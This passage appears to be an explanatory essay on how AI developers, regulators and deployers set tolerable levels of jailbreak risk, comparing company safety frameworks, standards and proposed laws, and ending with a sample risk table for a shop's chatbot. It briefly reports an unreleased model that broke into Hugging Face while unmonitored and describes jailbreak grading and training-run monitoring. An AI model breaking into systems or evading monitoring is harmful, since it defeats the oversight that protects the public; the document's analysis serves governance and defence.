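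The clearinghouse is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. A central collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would be a tempting target for spies and criminals, and each extra organisation that receives a report could leak it. The clearinghouse could reduce these risks by sending each developer only the reports that affect its own models and by deleting the harmful answers once specialists have graded them.

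Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released a small version in July 2026. Their free tool, FLARE-AI, sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool can deliver a report to a developer, but the developer chooses whether to respond.

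## Written limits in company policies, standards and law

Grading jailbreaks is useful only if someone has agreed in advance what to do about each grade. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set limits only for the most severe harms, so they don't help a parcel firm decide how much swearing to accept from its language model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, contains the company's own rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU law.

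### Which abilities trigger stronger safeguards

Anthropic has two thresholds for misuse, both covering chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon, capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise do the work.

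Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.4 didn't add one, though it took effect a week after Claude Fable 5 returned from a shutdown over a hacking jailbreak. Anthropic explains that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that other rules cover other concerns. Fable 5's hacking classifiers therefore go beyond what the misuse thresholds require.

OpenAI sets tiers for both kinds of misuse:

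| Tier | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help for experts |
| 2 | Removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from carrying out more attacks | Gives novices meaningful help to make a known threat |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process unaided |

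The upper two tiers roughly match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, launched on 17 November, are also rated Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical abilities. OpenAI can therefore still release a model that reaches the top level, but it must first have safeguards in place that meet a higher standard.

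Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, they cover weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, and depend on whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. This test is close to the formula for added harm, although Google gives no figure for "severe". The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

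OpenAI judges a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic judges its second threshold against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, so a rival's release can't make a model seem less dangerous by comparison.

### How strong the safeguards must be

OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it requires the same during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to "acceptable levels" of risk and "appropriate safety margins". Testers cannot tell from these phrases what share of attacks may succeed or how many hours a jailbreak should take.

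OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the results of a single round of ability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it deployed in May 2025. Someone could check that promise by having the same people attack the old and new systems for the same number of hours. But attackers have improved since 2025, so a classifier could be as robust as the old one and still fail today.

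Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the first threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

For new weapons, the more destructive kind, Anthropic commits itself to less than it asks of the industry. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. In its own plan, it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats. It doesn't state that it expects to meet its own recommendation.

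Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic gave up that unilateral promise in February 2026. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

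Anthropic is right that one company can't solve this problem of joint action. But under the old promise, employees and outsiders knew exactly when the company had to stop. The new policy requires a delay only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only when Anthropic has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its leading competitors are acting safely. Anthropic can still pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

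### Who accepts the remaining risk

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it.

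That extra step is sensible because the argument from availability is easy to abuse. Anthropic must also publish how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. It promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have a separate oversight role under EU rules. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment.

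At all three companies, people who work for the developer or sit on its board accept a risk that would fall mostly on the public. A separate committee can catch a careless decision, but its members still have reasons to want the model released.

OpenAI also has to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. This is a useful rule for any organisation. For example, if a company accepts a risk because a jailbreak takes experts several days, it should automatically reopen the decision when a new method takes ten minutes.

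### OpenAI's revision and its safety cases

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to Astra's hacking ability and the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule based on capability thresholds has this weakness, because if a company underestimates a model, the safeguards it needs stay off.

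OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels.

In late September, OpenAI set out early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI models behave in unexpected ways and the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

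These safety cases are mainly about keeping a model under control during training. Unlike the example by Clymer and colleagues, they don't focus on misuse by customers, so OpenAI's guidelines wouldn't determine how many jailbreaks the company is prepared to accept after release.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside organisations test the protections against misuse. OpenAI also says it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

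A delayed product is better evidence that a limit works than a phrase like "sufficiently minimized", because the delay costs the company money. Outsiders still can't tell which standard the model failed to meet, or by how much.

### Few numbers and few outside checks

Critics complain that these limits are seldom quantitative and that independent auditors seldom check them. The policies largely bear this out.

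OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company doesn't publish what probability of such an incident it would accept, and a limit on expected harm needs both a severity and a probability.

Anthropic's recommendation that attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe has the same gap. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.3%. Under the policy's wording, one reviewer could correctly call the increase significant because the risk doubled, and another could correctly call it insignificant because the risk rose by only 0.15 percentage points.

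About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. This review does not assess whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic must also get an outside review of a risk report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

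An analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes but calls the new governance section "thin", and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI has gone a little further on external accountability. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has only just begun.

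Anthropic's policy has gaps, but other developers' policies are weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in 12 companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for having a comparatively established safety framework, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

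Developers have reasons for setting limits in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It once required a sixfold buffer between the computing power behind its tested models and the level at which a model might become dangerous, but dropped the figure because nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

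Numerical limits can also lead to poor work. In its 2024 review of the first version of the policy, Anthropic admitted finishing one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

These are good arguments against fixing the tests in advance, but weaker ones against fixing the limit. A town can keep its speed limit at 30 while the police replace their radar guns. The late tests also show why numbers are useful. Anthropic could see that it had missed a three-month deadline by three days, and admit it publicly, whereas "sufficiently minimized" gives no number to check against.

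The best argument for qualitative limits is that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe accurately enough to enforce a number. But a developer could still publish measurable limits for its safeguards, such as how many hours its experts should need to find a universal jailbreak, how quickly it will fix one, and what rate of false refusals it will accept. OpenAI already gives figures like these for controlling its own models, such as the 30 minutes for an alert.

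### What standards and law require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Under the framework, tolerance depends on the organisation and the use, and laws and industry norms can influence it. Where a sector has no established guidelines, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. A firm can therefore follow the framework and still set a very loose limit, as long as it does so deliberately.

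NIST's more specific guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), reached its second public draft in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, measure it, and make sure it is under control before release. This guidance is voluntary too, and it doesn't set a common numerical limit.

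The EU comes closer to telling companies how to set a limit. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, or other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. They must allow a safety margin, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is.

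The developer defines the tiers itself, but they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches the highest hacking tier in its Frontier Governance Framework, so the company may need to add a higher one.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but lets them set the thresholds. A company that breaks its published framework can face penalties, so even a vague promise has some legal force.

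Three federal proposals would move part of the decision to the US government. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | How it would change the decision |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
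| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but the act sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for some harm their models cause |

The MONITOR Act would shift the most decision-making power to the government, because a developer couldn't release a model until the government agreed. Any of the three proposals would give officials a clearer procedure than they had in June 2026, when they used export law against Fable 5. Officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much, using the same uncertain estimates as the companies.

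OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In the meantime, it has backed several California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Neither bill would set a limit on harmful output, but better auditors would make it easier to check the limits companies set for themselves.

### A statement for an online shop

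A deployer with an ordinary chatbot can write something much shorter and more exact. Take the shop from the earlier example, whose assistant handles about 5 million conversations a year. Its board might adopt this statement:

> The shop accepts that people will sometimes trick its assistant into being rude. It will find and promptly fix faults that could mislead or hurt customers. It has no appetite for helping anyone cause serious harm, and will switch the assistant off after a single confirmed case.

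That is the appetite. Managers then turn it into limits that somebody can check (all the figures are illustrative):

| | Tolerated | Tested and fixed within a set time | Never accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Swearing, rude poems about the shop | Slurs, scam messages in the shop's name, unsafe advice about a product | Practical help with weapons or violence, encouragement of self-harm, sexual content about children |
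| Limit | One conversation in 10,000 | Fix within five working days, or one day if the method is public | No confirmed cases |
| Test | Software scans every conversation and staff read what it flags | 300 hostile requests, ten tries each, before launch and after every update | The supplier's safety results, plus a check that the assistant refuses plain requests |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of engineering | Chief executive |
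| Trigger for review | 20 offensive replies in a week, or false refusals above 0.5% | A missed deadline, or the same fault twice in three months | One confirmed case, a change of model, or news of a universal jailbreak for it |

The first limit matches the roughly 500 offensive replies a year that the filter let through in the earlier example, so a stricter limit would require a better filter.

At that rate the shop should expect about ten offensive replies a week. If the replies are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more in a week only about once in five or six years, so a week with 20 probably means that something has changed, such as a trick spreading online or a faulty update.

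The limit on false refusals stops the head of customer service from meeting the first target by blocking everyone. At a false refusal rate of 0.5%, half the break-even rate, the filter still leaves the shop $25,000 a year better off.

To be reasonably sure of meeting the one-in-10,000 limit, staff would need to read about 30,000 random conversations and find nothing offensive, so the shop needs software to scan every conversation. Staff should also test the scanner now and then on replies known to be offensive, in case it misses many.

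The second column has the same problem, because an assistant that passes the test on all 300 hostile requests could still fail about 1% of similar ones. The deadlines are there because the test will miss some faults. They start when the shop learns of a fault, whether from its own test, a customer or a newspaper.

The shop can't do much of its own testing for the worst harms, because it has no specialists to judge weapons instructions and its staff shouldn't be trying to obtain them. It should ask the supplier who tested the model, whether the testers could adapt their attacks, and how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak. It can also limit the assistant to questions about orders and products, although a jailbreak may get past that restriction.

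The chief executive owns this column because somebody has to accept the small risk that remains, and that person shouldn't be an engineer who will be blamed for delaying the launch. The duty manager should be able to switch the assistant off at any hour without asking anyone, but only the chief executive should be able to switch it back on. While it is off, customers can use an ordinary menu or a second model that the shop has already tested.

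The shop would need to rewrite the statement before letting the assistant issue refunds or access customers' accounts. A trick that had only embarrassed the shop could then cost it money or expose someone's home address, so the shop would have to add both harms to the table.
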